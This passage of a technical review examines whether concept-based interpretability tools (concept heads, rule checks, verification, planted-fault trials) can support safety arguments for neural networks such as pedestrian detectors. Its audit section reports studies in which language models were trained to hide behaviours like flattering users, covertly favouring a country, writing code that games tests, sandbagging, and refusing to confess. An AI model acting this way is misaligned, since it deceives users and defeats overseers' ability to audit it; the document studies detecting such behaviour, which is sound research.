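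They also corrected for uncertainty in the head's weights, but this barely changed how well the alarms worked. Good calibration alone doesn't show that a head is good. If arms fill 2% of all pixels, a head that outputs 0.02 everywhere is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish arms from anything else.

### The rule on two object detectors

Schwalbe and colleagues used MS COCO photographs to test the rule on Mask R-CNN and on EfficientDet D1, a detector about a third its size. The ranges in the table cover the different logics, with and without the correction.

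| | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set IoU of the eye head | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Set IoU of the leg head | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Set IoU of the arm head | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Set IoU of the ankle head | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Set IoU of the wrist head | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Rule compliance, averaged over pixels | 0.991–0.994 | 0.975–0.988 |
| AUC of the alarm for whole images | 0.619–0.632 | 0.671–0.696 |
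| Best F1 of the alarm for whole images | 0.455–0.466 | 0.749–0.755 |

Compliance can be near 0.99 even with such weak heads, because most pixels show no body part and the rule holds there whatever the detector does. Suppose body parts fill 2% of all pixels and the heads find them perfectly. A detector that never reports a person would break the rule only on those pixels and would still score 0.98, well within EfficientDet's range. Mask R-CNN scored higher than EfficientDet under every version of the formula, so the score may still be of some use for comparing detectors.

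The alarm for whole images is closer to what a car needs. For each image, Schwalbe and colleagues averaged the alarm values within each 33-by-33-pixel window and took the highest average. This gives little weight to isolated pixels, such as those along the edge of a person where the coarse arm map extends past the box. They counted an image as faulty if at least half the pixels in any window belonged to an annotated person box that the detector had failed to cover.

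By this definition, 27.7% of the test images were faulty. An alarm that sounds on every image finds all the faulty ones with a precision of 0.277, so its F1 is 2 · 0.277 / 1.277, or 0.43. The monitor's best F1 for Mask R-CNN was 0.466, with the threshold that worked best on the same test images.

EfficientDet's 0.755 looks far better, but the 27.7% almost certainly doesn't apply to it. The paper gives one faulty share without naming the detector, and one can work out which it was from another reported score, F10, which strongly favours recall. For an alarm that always sounds, F10 depends only on the faulty share *q*:

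*F10 = 101q / (100q + 1)*

With *q* = 0.277 this gives 0.975, exactly the best F10 reported for Mask R-CNN. The best F10 for EfficientDet was 0.993. If an alarm that always sounds also scores best there, the faulty share is 57 to 60% and the F1 of such an alarm is between 0.72 and 0.75, so the monitor was hardly better than a constant alarm on EfficientDet either. Schwalbe and colleagues write that the rule recovered most of EfficientDet's errors, but sounding the alarm on every image would have recovered all of them at nearly the same precision.

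Image size may explain part of the difference in the share of faulty images. Mask R-CNN received images scaled to 400 pixels and EfficientDet received images scaled to 640, but the window was 33 pixels for both. A missed region covering less than half as much of the image could therefore make an EfficientDet image count as faulty.

The AUC does not depend on the share of faulty images, and values of 0.63 and 0.69 show that the monitor does better than chance. It is most useful at a strict threshold. For EfficientDet, it could reach a precision of 95% while finding 10% of the faulty images. In 1,000 images with 580 faulty ones, it would flag about 61, of which 58 would be faulty, and miss the other 522. It misses too many faults to protect a car well, but it is a good way to choose images for a person to study.

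In the images with the lowest truth values, the researchers found that Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small when an object in front of a person split the visible body into separate parts. It also seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered. Developers can try to address such weaknesses, for instance by adding training images of partly hidden people.

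Fuzzy logic helped most at the default threshold of 0.5, where it raised the F1 for Mask R-CNN from about 0.15, with true-or-false logic, to as much as 0.30. With tuned thresholds, the two kinds of logic had nearly equal F1 scores. On F0.1, which strongly favours precision, fuzzy logic still did better for Mask R-CNN (up to 0.49 against 0.42) but not for EfficientDet.

They also tried the reverse rule, "a person should have a body part", to find boxes with nobody in them. Only 1.6% of Mask R-CNN's boxes were empty in this way. The alarm ranked them well, with an AUC of 0.93, but its best F1 was only 0.25 because they were rare. An assessor who saw only the AUC would expect far fewer false alarms than the alarm produces.

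### What a formal proof covers

Testing a few thousand photographs cannot establish condition 3, however good the scores are. Schwalbe's dissertation points out that testing two inputs supports a conclusion about the inputs between them only if we know every factor that affects the output and differs between the two tested inputs. Nobody has a complete list of these factors for a neural network.

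Formal verification instead covers every input in a defined region. It works well with linear heads, because the condition for a head to output "arm" is a linear inequality on the layer's activations. Suppose a layer has two activations, *a₁* and *a₂*, each between 0 and 1. The head outputs "arm" if *a₁* ≥ 0.5, and the detector outputs "person" if *a₁* + *a₂* ≥ 0.4. Whenever the head outputs "arm", *a₁* + *a₂* is at least 0.5, because *a₂* can't be negative, so the detector also outputs "person". The rule "arm implies person" therefore holds for every pair of activations in the region, including those that no test has produced.

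But if a real arm produces *a₁* = 0.3 and *a₂* = 0, the head reports no arm and the detector reports no person. The rule still holds, as the proof guarantees, because the proof applies to the head's output rather than to actual arms.

The proof also holds only inside the chosen region. If each pixel may differ from one photograph by at most 1% of the brightness range, the proof doesn't cover the same pedestrian half a step to the left. The region can instead be a set of activations at a later layer, as in the example, but then somebody has to show that real street scenes produce activations inside it.

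*Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) reviews several attempts to bring concepts into verification. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng and colleagues, 2020) stated its specifications close to the output layer, using an additional attached network, but did not break them down into separate concepts. *Neuro-symbolic verification of deep neural networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) trained separate networks to recognise the concepts. This takes more training and, as with a separate limb detector, does not show what the examined network has learned.

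*Concept-Based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal et al., 2024) uses a CLIP-type model to connect words with a network's activations, which avoids having to fit a head on labelled images. Dankworth and colleagues object that such models blur terms for similar-looking shapes, such as "circle" and "octagon", which distinguish a speed limit sign from a stop sign. They add that the approach works on a single layer, although simple shapes may appear in earlier layers and fade later.

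### Rules that a program can read

Verification becomes much easier if the network itself computes its answer with logical rules. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) presents a concept model that learns such rules. A neural network predicts a few basic concepts from the image. For every other concept, and for the answer, the model has a short list of rules, and another neural network picks which one to apply to the current image.

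Suppose the model has learned two rules for "person":

- person ← arm
- person ← leg AND NOT dummy

To check a requirement, one writes the whole list as a single formula, with extra variables *s₁* and *s₂* for which rule the model picks, exactly one of them being true:

*person = (s₁ AND arm) OR (s₂ AND leg AND NOT dummy)*

A model checker, a program that searches all combinations of truth values, can then look for a case that breaks "arm implies person". Here it finds that if an arm is visible, no leg is visible and the model picks the second rule, the answer is "no person". This may be a false alarm, because the checker assumes that any rule can be picked in any situation, while the network that picks the rule might never choose the second one in this case. The engineer could respond by removing the second rule, since Debot and colleagues let experts edit or prescribe rules during training.

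If the checker finds no counterexample, the guarantee covers every combination of concept values, and therefore every image, including unforeseen scenes. But "arm" in the rule still refers to the first network's output, not to an actual arm in the image. Debot and colleagues describe the check but do not include one in their experiments, which measure accuracy and the effect of correcting concepts.

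For a network that wasn't built this way, one can learn rules that imitate it. Schwalbe's dissertation describes an experiment on generated pictures of faces, in which a rule-learning program used the outputs of concept heads to search for logical rules that reproduce the network's decisions. To improve the match, the researchers trained the program on images near the point where the network changes its answer. The resulting rules matched the network well and are easy for an auditor to read. However, a proof about the rules applies to the network only where the two agree, and the rare images on which they differ might include dangerous cases.

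### Searching for counterexamples

If a rule is too hard to prove, one can search for an input that violates it. An adversarial attack looks for a small change to an image that makes a network answer wrongly. The standard method, PGD, calculates how each pixel affects the answer, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that makes a wrong answer more likely, and repeats this while keeping the total change within a limit.

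Dankworth and colleagues apply the same search to a rule, such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign". Fuzzy logic turns the rule into a formula whose value mostly changes smoothly, so PGD can lower its truth value just as it would lower a class score. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) had proposed this a year earlier, in a position paper with the same main title, and hypothesised that retraining on the resulting images would be especially efficient.

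The 2026 paper proves that an attack on such a rule never has a larger set of successful outputs than an ordinary attack on the rule's class. The table shows why for an image of a stop sign.

| Heads detect red and octagonal | Network says stop sign | Ordinary attack succeeds | Attack on the rule succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
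| No | No | Yes | No |

The network breaks the rule when it does not predict a stop sign even though the heads detect both concepts. Every such case is also an ordinary misclassification. Counterexamples to the rule are a smaller, more specific set, but that doesn't make them easier to find, and one may still exist if the search fails.

A counterexample can also come from an error in the concept head. For the reverse rule, "stop sign implies octagonal", an attack can succeed by stopping the octagon head from activating on an image that the network still classifies correctly. Dankworth and colleagues present this as a failure that ordinary attacks would overlook, but it may equally show that the small added head is vulnerable to attack, which is a failure of condition 1.

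### Retraining on broken rules

In 2020, Schwalbe and Schels proposed enforcing a rule by retraining on counterexamples, but they did not test the idea. Dankworth and colleagues have now tested it by retraining five types of image classifier on German traffic signs, using equal numbers of clean and attacked images. They also trained a second set of networks on images with a small rectangle at the left edge, in a different colour for each class, which the networks could use as a shortcut.

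The first three numeric columns show F1 scores on images without an attack, for the networks with the shortcut. The last two show scores under an ordinary PGD attack, for networks trained on normal images.

| Network | Shortcut, before retraining | Shortcut, standard retraining | Shortcut, rule retraining | Under attack, standard retraining | Under attack, rule retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
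| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.906 | 0.822 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.788 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.667 | 0.664 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.866 | 0.689 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.943 | 0.938 |

Rule retraining repaired the networks with the shortcut better than standard retraining did in three of five cases, by 0.5 to 2 percentage points. As a control, Dankworth and colleagues also retrained networks on images changed to make the rules hold more often. Those networks scored about the same as after standard retraining, which suggests that the small gain comes from targeting broken rules. But networks retrained with any kind of attack showed nearly all of the improvement. The paper reports no results for retraining on clean images alone, so it is unclear how much the attacks contributed.

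Against ordinary attacks, rule retraining scored lower than standard retraining in all 15 combinations of network and dataset, though often only slightly. Standard retraining had an advantage because its networks had already trained on this kind of attack. The attacks were also rather strong for traffic signs. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3, a limit the researchers had chosen on handwritten digits. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, a change that large is easy to see.

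The results in the paper's appendix matter more to an engineer who wants to enforce a rule. On traffic signs changed to break the rules, LeNet-5 satisfied the rules in only 21% of checks. Rule retraining raised this to 84.1%, but standard retraining, which ignores the rules, raised it to 83.9%. For the vision transformer, standard retraining reached 65% and rule retraining 56%. On unattacked digits, all five networks satisfied their rules less often after rule retraining than before.

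Another experiment applied the method to a small language model that judges whether a function written in C is vulnerable. Heads detect five properties of the code, including unsafe memory operations and bounds checks, with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.95. Under the rule, a function is vulnerable if it contains an unsafe memory operation and at least one aggravating factor, such as a missing bounds check. The attack edits code rather than pixels. It renames variables, inserts comments or adds code that never runs, none of which affects what the program does.

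In each run, about 27,000 altered functions changed the model's answer, but only about 2,500 changed whether the rule held. The researchers trained on equal numbers of each. On unaltered code, F1 was 0.569 before this training, 0.423 after standard training and 0.587 after rule training. Rule training has the advantage of avoiding the drop, but its small gain over the original model is well within the variation between runs. These scores also don't show whether the training made the model more resistant to altered code.

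### How a network can keep rules and still use a shortcut

Dankworth and colleagues decided not to use rule compliance as their main measure, because a rule counts as satisfied whenever its condition is not detected. In their results, choosing between two vision transformers by compliance would have favoured the one that had learned to read coloured rectangles as a shortcut. It satisfied 87% of the rules with an F1 of only 0.13, while the same type of network without the shortcut satisfied 83% with an F1 of 0.92.

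Retraining VGG-16 on normal traffic signs raised compliance from 91% to 96%, even though the heads for symbols such as "30" and "STOP" stopped working almost entirely, with their mean F1 falling from 0.65 to 0.02. The heads were kept fixed while the network changed. If the "STOP" head never detects its symbol, a rule such as "it is a stop sign if and only if it is octagonal, red and marked STOP" fails only when the network reports a stop sign. If the network does that on 4% of the images, compliance is 96%.

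These heads had been fitted more carefully than most, on images that combined shapes, colours and symbols at random, including blue, diamond-shaped stop signs, so that a head could not infer one concept from another. So even heads that are good at the start offer no protection unless someone tests them again after retraining.

The remedy for pedestrian detection is to measure compliance only at the pixels where the rule applies. Suppose a test set has a million pixels, annotators marked 20,000 of them as arms, and the detector finds no person at 5,000 of those. Compliance is 99.5% over all pixels but only 75% over the arm pixels. The arm pixels have to come from the annotators, because using the concept head's output would leave out any arms the head missed.

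### Good rules and bad rules

Even a rule that passes this stricter count may be a bad one. One of the eight traffic-sign rules listed in the paper by Dankworth and colleagues equates "no entry" with "circular and white with a red border". That description also fits every speed limit sign in their rule set. A network that correctly recognises a 30 km/h sign and its border must break this rule, and training it to comply would make it worse. Similar mistakes could easily get into rules about people in traffic, given that this one got into a list of eight rules about standardised signs.

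The rule for C code is plausible but not strictly true. A function can safely copy data without checking the length if the code that calls it has already checked it.

Schwalbe and colleagues also warn that rules based on anatomy may protect some people less than others. The rule "limbs belong to a person" gives no extra protection to a wheelchair user whose arms and legs are under a blanket, and such a person could be among those the detector is worst at recognising.

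A direct test of condition 4 would enforce a rule in one detector but not in an otherwise identical one, then compare how many pedestrians each misses and how often each causes unnecessary braking. None of these studies did that. Mask R-CNN followed the rules more closely and was more accurate than EfficientDet, but it is also a larger and quite different network.

The enforced detector would also have to be checked again in full. Schwalbe's dissertation warns that retraining a network on one problem can change its behaviour on unrelated images, so the earlier evidence no longer applies. For condition 3, this means a proof is valid only for one set of weights. After every update, the engineer has to repeat the proof and refit, or at least retest, the heads.

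## Trials with planted faults and with human inspectors

An engineer with an accurate arm head, careful ablations and a well-chosen rule might still overlook a dangerous fault because she never thought to test for it. Showing that each tool works therefore does not show that the tools help people find faults. Researchers can test directly whether they help by building a known fault into a network and seeing whether inspectors find it.

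### How such a trial works

For a pedestrian detector, a trial could go like this:

1. The experimenters alter the training images so that people nearly always stand near street lights, and train some detectors on them. They train others on the original images.
2. They confirm the fault, for example by adding street lights to pictures of empty roads and counting how often the detector reports a person.
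3. They give both kinds of detector to inspectors who don't know which is which.
4. Some inspectors get concept tools, and the others get only the detector and its test results.
5. The experimenters count how many faulty detectors each group flags, and how many sound ones.

Suppose inspectors with concept tools flag 14 of 20 faulty networks, and inspectors without them flag 9. If both groups also flag 4 of 20 fault-free networks, the tools account for only five of the 14 detections. Most of the trials below lack either fault-free networks or inspectors without tools.

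A success is evidence for conditions 1 and 2 together, since the inspector has to identify a concept correctly and notice that the decision depends on it. (Dankworth and colleagues also planted a fault, the coloured rectangles on traffic-sign images, but they used it to test retraining and not inspection.)

### A hospital tag, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested three kinds of explanation, including TCAV. In one task, a network estimated a child's stage of development from an x-ray of the hand. They planted a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of children before puberty, then added the signal to images of other children. A network counted as faulty if the signal changed its answer to "before puberty" more than 85% of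 the time, and as normal if no signal changed its answer that way more than 10% of the time.

The TCAV concepts were six parts of the hand and wrist, for which a radiologist had marked examples. When the researchers added "tag" or "stripes" to the list, TCAV showed that the faulty networks relied on them, but it did not show reliance on blur even when blur was on the list. With only the anatomical concepts, a statistical test could not distinguish the scores of faulty networks from those of normal ones, whichever signal the networks used. The test may have missed a real difference, but an inspector reading the scores from a chart would be unlikely to do better.

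They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (would definitely not recommend for use) to 5 (definitely would). The researchers warned one group about possible misleading signals. The table shows median ratings.

| What people saw | Normal, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Normal, warning | Faulty, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
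| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty classifier. This is a success for concept tools, since people with a warning but no explanation gave it a 4. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works without a warning. That seems slightly harsh, because TCAV and heat maps each lowered the rating by a point even then, although the resulting lukewarm 3 would not keep a faulty detector out of a car.

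*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may detect signals that nobody knows in advance. It proposes a common scale for comparing methods on such signals.

### Why a fixed list misses unsuspected faults

Suppose a layer of a detector contains three numbers, one each for "arm", "leg" and "street light". The table shows how fast the detector's score for "person" rises as each number increases.

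| | Arm | Leg | Street light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound detector | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Faulty detector | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

An inspector whose list contains only "arm" and "leg" gets the same two numbers from both detectors. More images or better heads would not help her tell the detectors apart, because they do not differ in anything she measures.

Other methods group a network's activations without a list of concepts. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* that the groups may make no sense to people, and that somebody still has to name them. Adebayo and colleagues discuss one such method, which cuts images into segments and groups similar ones. It could find a hospital tag but not a blur, because a blur isn't a segment.

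Network dissection can reveal an unsuspected street-light unit only if the labelled images include street lights. Its labels also depend heavily on which images are used. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) dissected 123 units of a scene classifier with two different parts of the Broden dataset. The labels were very different for 60 of the units, including one labelled "pool table" with one set and "horse" with the other. The paper also fitted concept vectors for 32 concepts on each set. Heads detected the concepts well on both sets, but the two vectors for the same concept had a mean cosine similarity of only about 0.08. Two inspectors using different images could therefore report different concepts for the same network.

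An engineer can at least check whether her list leaves out something important by erasing every listed concept from the layer and testing whether the detector still finds people. If it does, it relies either on something missing from the list or on copies of the listed concepts that the erasure left behind.

### Thousands of sentences as concepts

Another remedy is a list so long that it probably includes the fault. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, make this affordable by deriving concept vectors from words alone. They fit a linear map *h* from the features of a CLIP-type model to those of the network under inspection, and another map *g* in the opposite direction. For images, they can compute both models' features and fit the maps to match them. A sentence has features *t* only in the CLIP-type model, so they also require that it survives a round trip:

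*g(h(t)) ≈ t*

The concept vector for the sentence is *h(t)*, and its product with the gradient gives the sensitivity, as in TCAV. The gradient in the last layer before the output is the same for every image, so an inspector can rank thousands of sentences without any images.

Researchers planted a bias in a chest x-ray classifier by removing from its training data every patient who had a collapsed lung but no medical device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. As concepts, they used 5,000 sentences drawn at random from radiologists' reports. Of the 50 sentences that most raised the biased classifier's score for "collapsed lung", 44 mentioned devices and 2 concerned a collapsed lung. For a normally trained classifier, the counts were 13 and 28.

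Nobody had to suspect tubes in advance, because radiologists mention them in reports anyway. They would be much less likely to mention a blurred background or the make of the scanner, so a fault of that kind could still go unnoticed. A quarter of the normal classifier's top sentences mentioned devices even though nobody had planted a fault in it, so someone with only one network to inspect could mistake such a result for a fault. The researchers also knew what they had planted when they sorted the sentences.

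### Planted triggers

Some planted faults are triggers, rare features that change a network's answer. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in ResNet50. Four were patches pasted into the image, four were styles applied to the whole image, such as wood grain, and four were everyday objects. One of the objects, a fork, made the network more likely to answer "cicada". To plant a patch or style, they altered only one training image in 3,000. Overall accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points, but an ordinary test set would not have shown that forks were a trigger.

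They then applied nine methods that generate or select pictures of whatever pushes the network towards the wrong answer. A thousand people, in groups of 100, saw pictures from one method or from all nine and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. None of the methods raised the average success rate above 50%, and none worked for the style triggers.

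Casper and colleagues also tested pictures of single internal units. For each trigger, they found the ten units in the second-to-last layer that most increased the wrong answer and generated a picture of what activates each one. These pictures helped people less than pictures made for the output unit alone. Casper and colleagues suspect that the network recognises a trigger with many units together, and that most of the ten pictures showed things unrelated to it.

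The network also contained four secret triggers, which contestants tried to identify in a competition. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that two of five entries named all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One of the two was TextCAVs, so a concept method can find faults that its user did not know about. But the contestants were experts using their own methods, and they knew there were triggers to find. The automatic version of TextCAVs also looked for concepts that affected this network but not a clean classifier for the same classes, and an engineer with a single detector has no clean classifier to compare it with.

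A US intelligence research programme ran planted-trigger trials on a much larger scale. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), mostly covers automatic detectors, which either check the weights for odd statistics or try to reconstruct the trigger. Detectors that worked for images often failed for text, and adapting them took considerable work. The programme also found that networks develop similar weaknesses without an attacker, for example by associating cows with grass. This makes planted triggers somewhat more relevant to accidental faults.

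### Audits of language models

The largest recent trial of inspection tools uses language models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. These combinations gave 56 models.

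The inspector was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. There were 16 runs for every model and tool, which allows much finer comparisons than a trial with a few human teams.

Without an extra tool, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used another language model to write many varied prompts and did not examine the tested model's internals. The most successful of them reached 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. Pushing the activations along an "honesty" vector lowered success to 22.3%, partly because it caused models to report faults they didn't have.

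Sparse autoencoders did help in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. For one of them, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs without a tool and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features were related to AI governance, but two of the prompt-writing tools each succeeded in 15 of 16. In another case, the model secretly wrote code that just returned the answers expected by the tests. The features were related to programming contests, which was a good clue, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour.

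Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, meaning that the inspector can fail to form the right hypothesis even when the tool reveals the right evidence. They think better agents may narrow the gap, and Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model now available.

Success also depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of training and 22.2% for the hardest. Tools that use the model's internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest type, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the tougher training against confessions.

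Human teams did better in an earlier game by Marks and colleagues (2025). Sheshadri and colleagues report that three out of four teams found a hidden objective. This is weak evidence for sparse autoencoders in particular, because semantic search, which doesn't need one, was also a good baseline there.

In both trials, every model the inspectors examined had a planted fault, so neither trial shows how often inspectors would flag a model without one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include harmless models. The inspectors at first flagged all three harmless models and missed one of two faulty ones. The researchers note that ten models in total are too few to estimate detection rates.

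### Sparse autoencoders against linear heads

If the inspector already suspects a particular concept, a linear head seems to be a better tool than a sparse autoencoder. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested both in 2025 on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that differed from the training data. The linear heads did better and also needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

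That comparison is not quite fair to sparse autoencoders, whose main promise is to reveal concepts nobody has named. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also looked at this. Sparse autoencoders at first seemed promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simpler methods gave similar results. The researchers write in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that they had wanted sparse autoencoders to win, but that each early gain disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

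A possible reason is that the autoencoders miss most of the features in a network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four designs on artificial data with known features. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, even though their copies of the data captured about 71% of its variation. If real networks were similar and a fault corresponded to one feature, searching the autoencoder's features would miss the fault more than nine times out of ten.

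### How much people can take in

Longer lists help only if people can use them. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether 125 people recruited online could do so. Their explanations gave each concept a weight for each kind of scene. For example, "bed" counted in favour of "bedroom". Participants ticked the concepts they saw in a picture, saw the resulting scores for four scenes, and guessed which scene the network had chosen. A comparison group saw ten example images for each scene instead.

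| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per picture | Correct guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues used only pictures for which ticking every concept correctly would put the right scene at the top, so most of the mistakes came from people overlooking or misjudging concepts. The advantage over example images was under five points, which is small given that scores within each group had a standard deviation of over 20 points. Ranking the concepts in a long list, as TextCAVs does, reduces the inspector's work because they read only the top of the list.

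Explanations of single units also help people only a little. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed people two copies of a photograph, each with a different patch covered, and asked which copy would activate a unit more. People were right 68% of the time when they also saw generated pictures of what the unit responds to, and 60% of the time without those pictures. Real photographs that strongly activate the unit helped about as much. The study tested 323 people online and two experts, its lead authors, whose results showed the same pattern.

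*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports a larger study, covering 767 units in nine image classifiers, with over 1,900 participants. Participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images activates it more. With real photographs as examples, they were right about 80% of the time, and newer classifiers were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. But the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. With slightly less extreme images, accuracy dropped sharply, and it fell almost to chance when the examples were generated pictures. A safety assessor needs to know how a unit behaves on ordinary street scenes, where its activation is seldom extreme.

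None of these studies tested professional safety assessors on a network from their own field. Such assessors might do better than online participants, but a sample of two lead authors is too small to tell.

### What "nothing found" is worth

If inspectors find a fault, the engineer can confirm it with new images, and it hardly matters how often their method works. If they find nothing, everything depends on how often they would have found a fault that was there. Let *d* be the share of faulty networks that they flag and *f* the share of sound networks that they flag by mistake. When they flag nothing, the odds that the network is faulty are multiplied by

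*(1 − d) / (1 − f)*

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious fault before the inspection, and inspectors flag 10% of sound networks.

| Share of faulty networks flagged | Chance of a fault after "nothing found" |
| --- | --- |
| 22% | 18% |
| 36% | 15% |
| 58% | 10% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 99% | 0.3% |

The first three rates are roughly those AuditBench reports for the hardest models, the agent without an extra tool, and the best tool. At these rates, a clean inspection barely changes what the engineer should believe. To cut the odds of a fault tenfold, inspectors would have to catch 91% of faulty networks, and to cut them a hundredfold, 99.1%. If inspectors flag sound networks as often as faulty ones, the factor is 1 and a clean inspection leaves the odds unchanged.

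A detection rate of around 90% therefore seems a reasonable minimum, but most of these trials had too few planted faults to demonstrate it. If inspectors find all of *n* faults, their true detection rate is at least 0.05^(1/n), with 95% confidence. Finding four out of four, as TextCAVs did in the competition, shows only that the rate is at least 47%. Showing 90% takes 29 faults without a miss, or 46 with one miss, and showing 99% takes 299 without a miss. The trial also needs enough sound networks to measure false alarms.

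Even then, the rate applies only to the kinds of fault in the trial. An average over Casper's triggers would hide that people could not find the style triggers, and a pedestrian detector might have a similar weakness in fog. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones because, according to Casper and colleagues, planting a trigger tends to tie it very strongly to the network's answer. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training like theirs changes only a small, readable part of what a model represents.

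Repeating the inspection with a second team helps less if both teams use the same concept list, because they will tend to miss the same faults. If each team missed half of all faults independently of the other, together they would miss a quarter.

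## Use in safety arguments, standards and deployed systems

Inspectors often miss planted faults, so engineers have little reason to base much of a safety argument on a concept head. Nobody in transport seems to have done so publicly, though research projects and draft arguments in that field include concept-level evidence as one item among many. The companies behind the largest language models do use heads to monitor their systems, but they rely on them for much less than a safety argument would.

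### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a software bug or a broken sensor. Its inspections are code reviews, which do not work on a network's weights. ISO 21448 covers hazards from the limits of a function that works as designed, for example when a detector runs exactly as programmed but misses a pedestrian at dusk. In the standard's terms, the detector has a "functional insufficiency" and dusk is the triggering condition.

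Neither standard requires that people be able to interpret a network. In *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a dissertation, Feifel makes the same point about existing safety standards in general, including DO-178C, the aviation software standard. But Feifel argues that interpretability would serve one of DO-178C's aims, which is to break software into parts with separate responsibilities.

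ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, in 2024. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, summarise it as covering insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI components, with general guidance on system architecture. Their summary mentions no requirement to inspect a network's internals, but it is only a few lines long, and the full document may still suggest doing so.

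In aviation, a process standard for certifying AI (ED-324) was reportedly due at the end of 2024 and still unpublished in January 2025. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, does ask for explanations in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. An applicant has to identify who needs an explanation and document a method that provides it. A concept head could be that method, but other methods could also qualify.

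Thomas and Conrad know of no universal set of rules for safety-critical machine learning in any industry. So if a manufacturer submits an arm head's score as evidence, the assessor has no agreed pass mark to compare it with.

### KI Absicherung

The German research project KI Absicherung ("safeguarding AI") tried to develop a safety argument for a pedestrian detector along the lines of ISO 21448. Germany's economics ministry funded it, and Continental was among the companies involved. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023) outlines the project's approach, in which engineers derive requirements for the data and the training, test the trained network, and use the measurements as evidence for an argument that applies to one defined operating environment.

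Schwalbe's overview sorts safety methods by whether they help engineers build the network well, check it afterwards, or catch its errors in operation. Concept heads are in the checking group, along with heat maps, formal verification and several kinds of testing. Her example is a pixel-by-pixel rule check like the one for limbs. She lists twelve concerns about neural networks, and concept heads seem to address mainly two of them: incomprehensible behaviour and insufficient plausibility. They do little about wrong labels in the test data or streets that change over time.

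Schwalbe also says that a method of producing evidence is acceptable only if it measures what the argument needs, is known to work, and is correctly applied. Claims about performance also need enough representative test data. For concept tools, the hardest condition to meet is probably being known to work, since TCAV missed planted faults that were not on its list of concepts.

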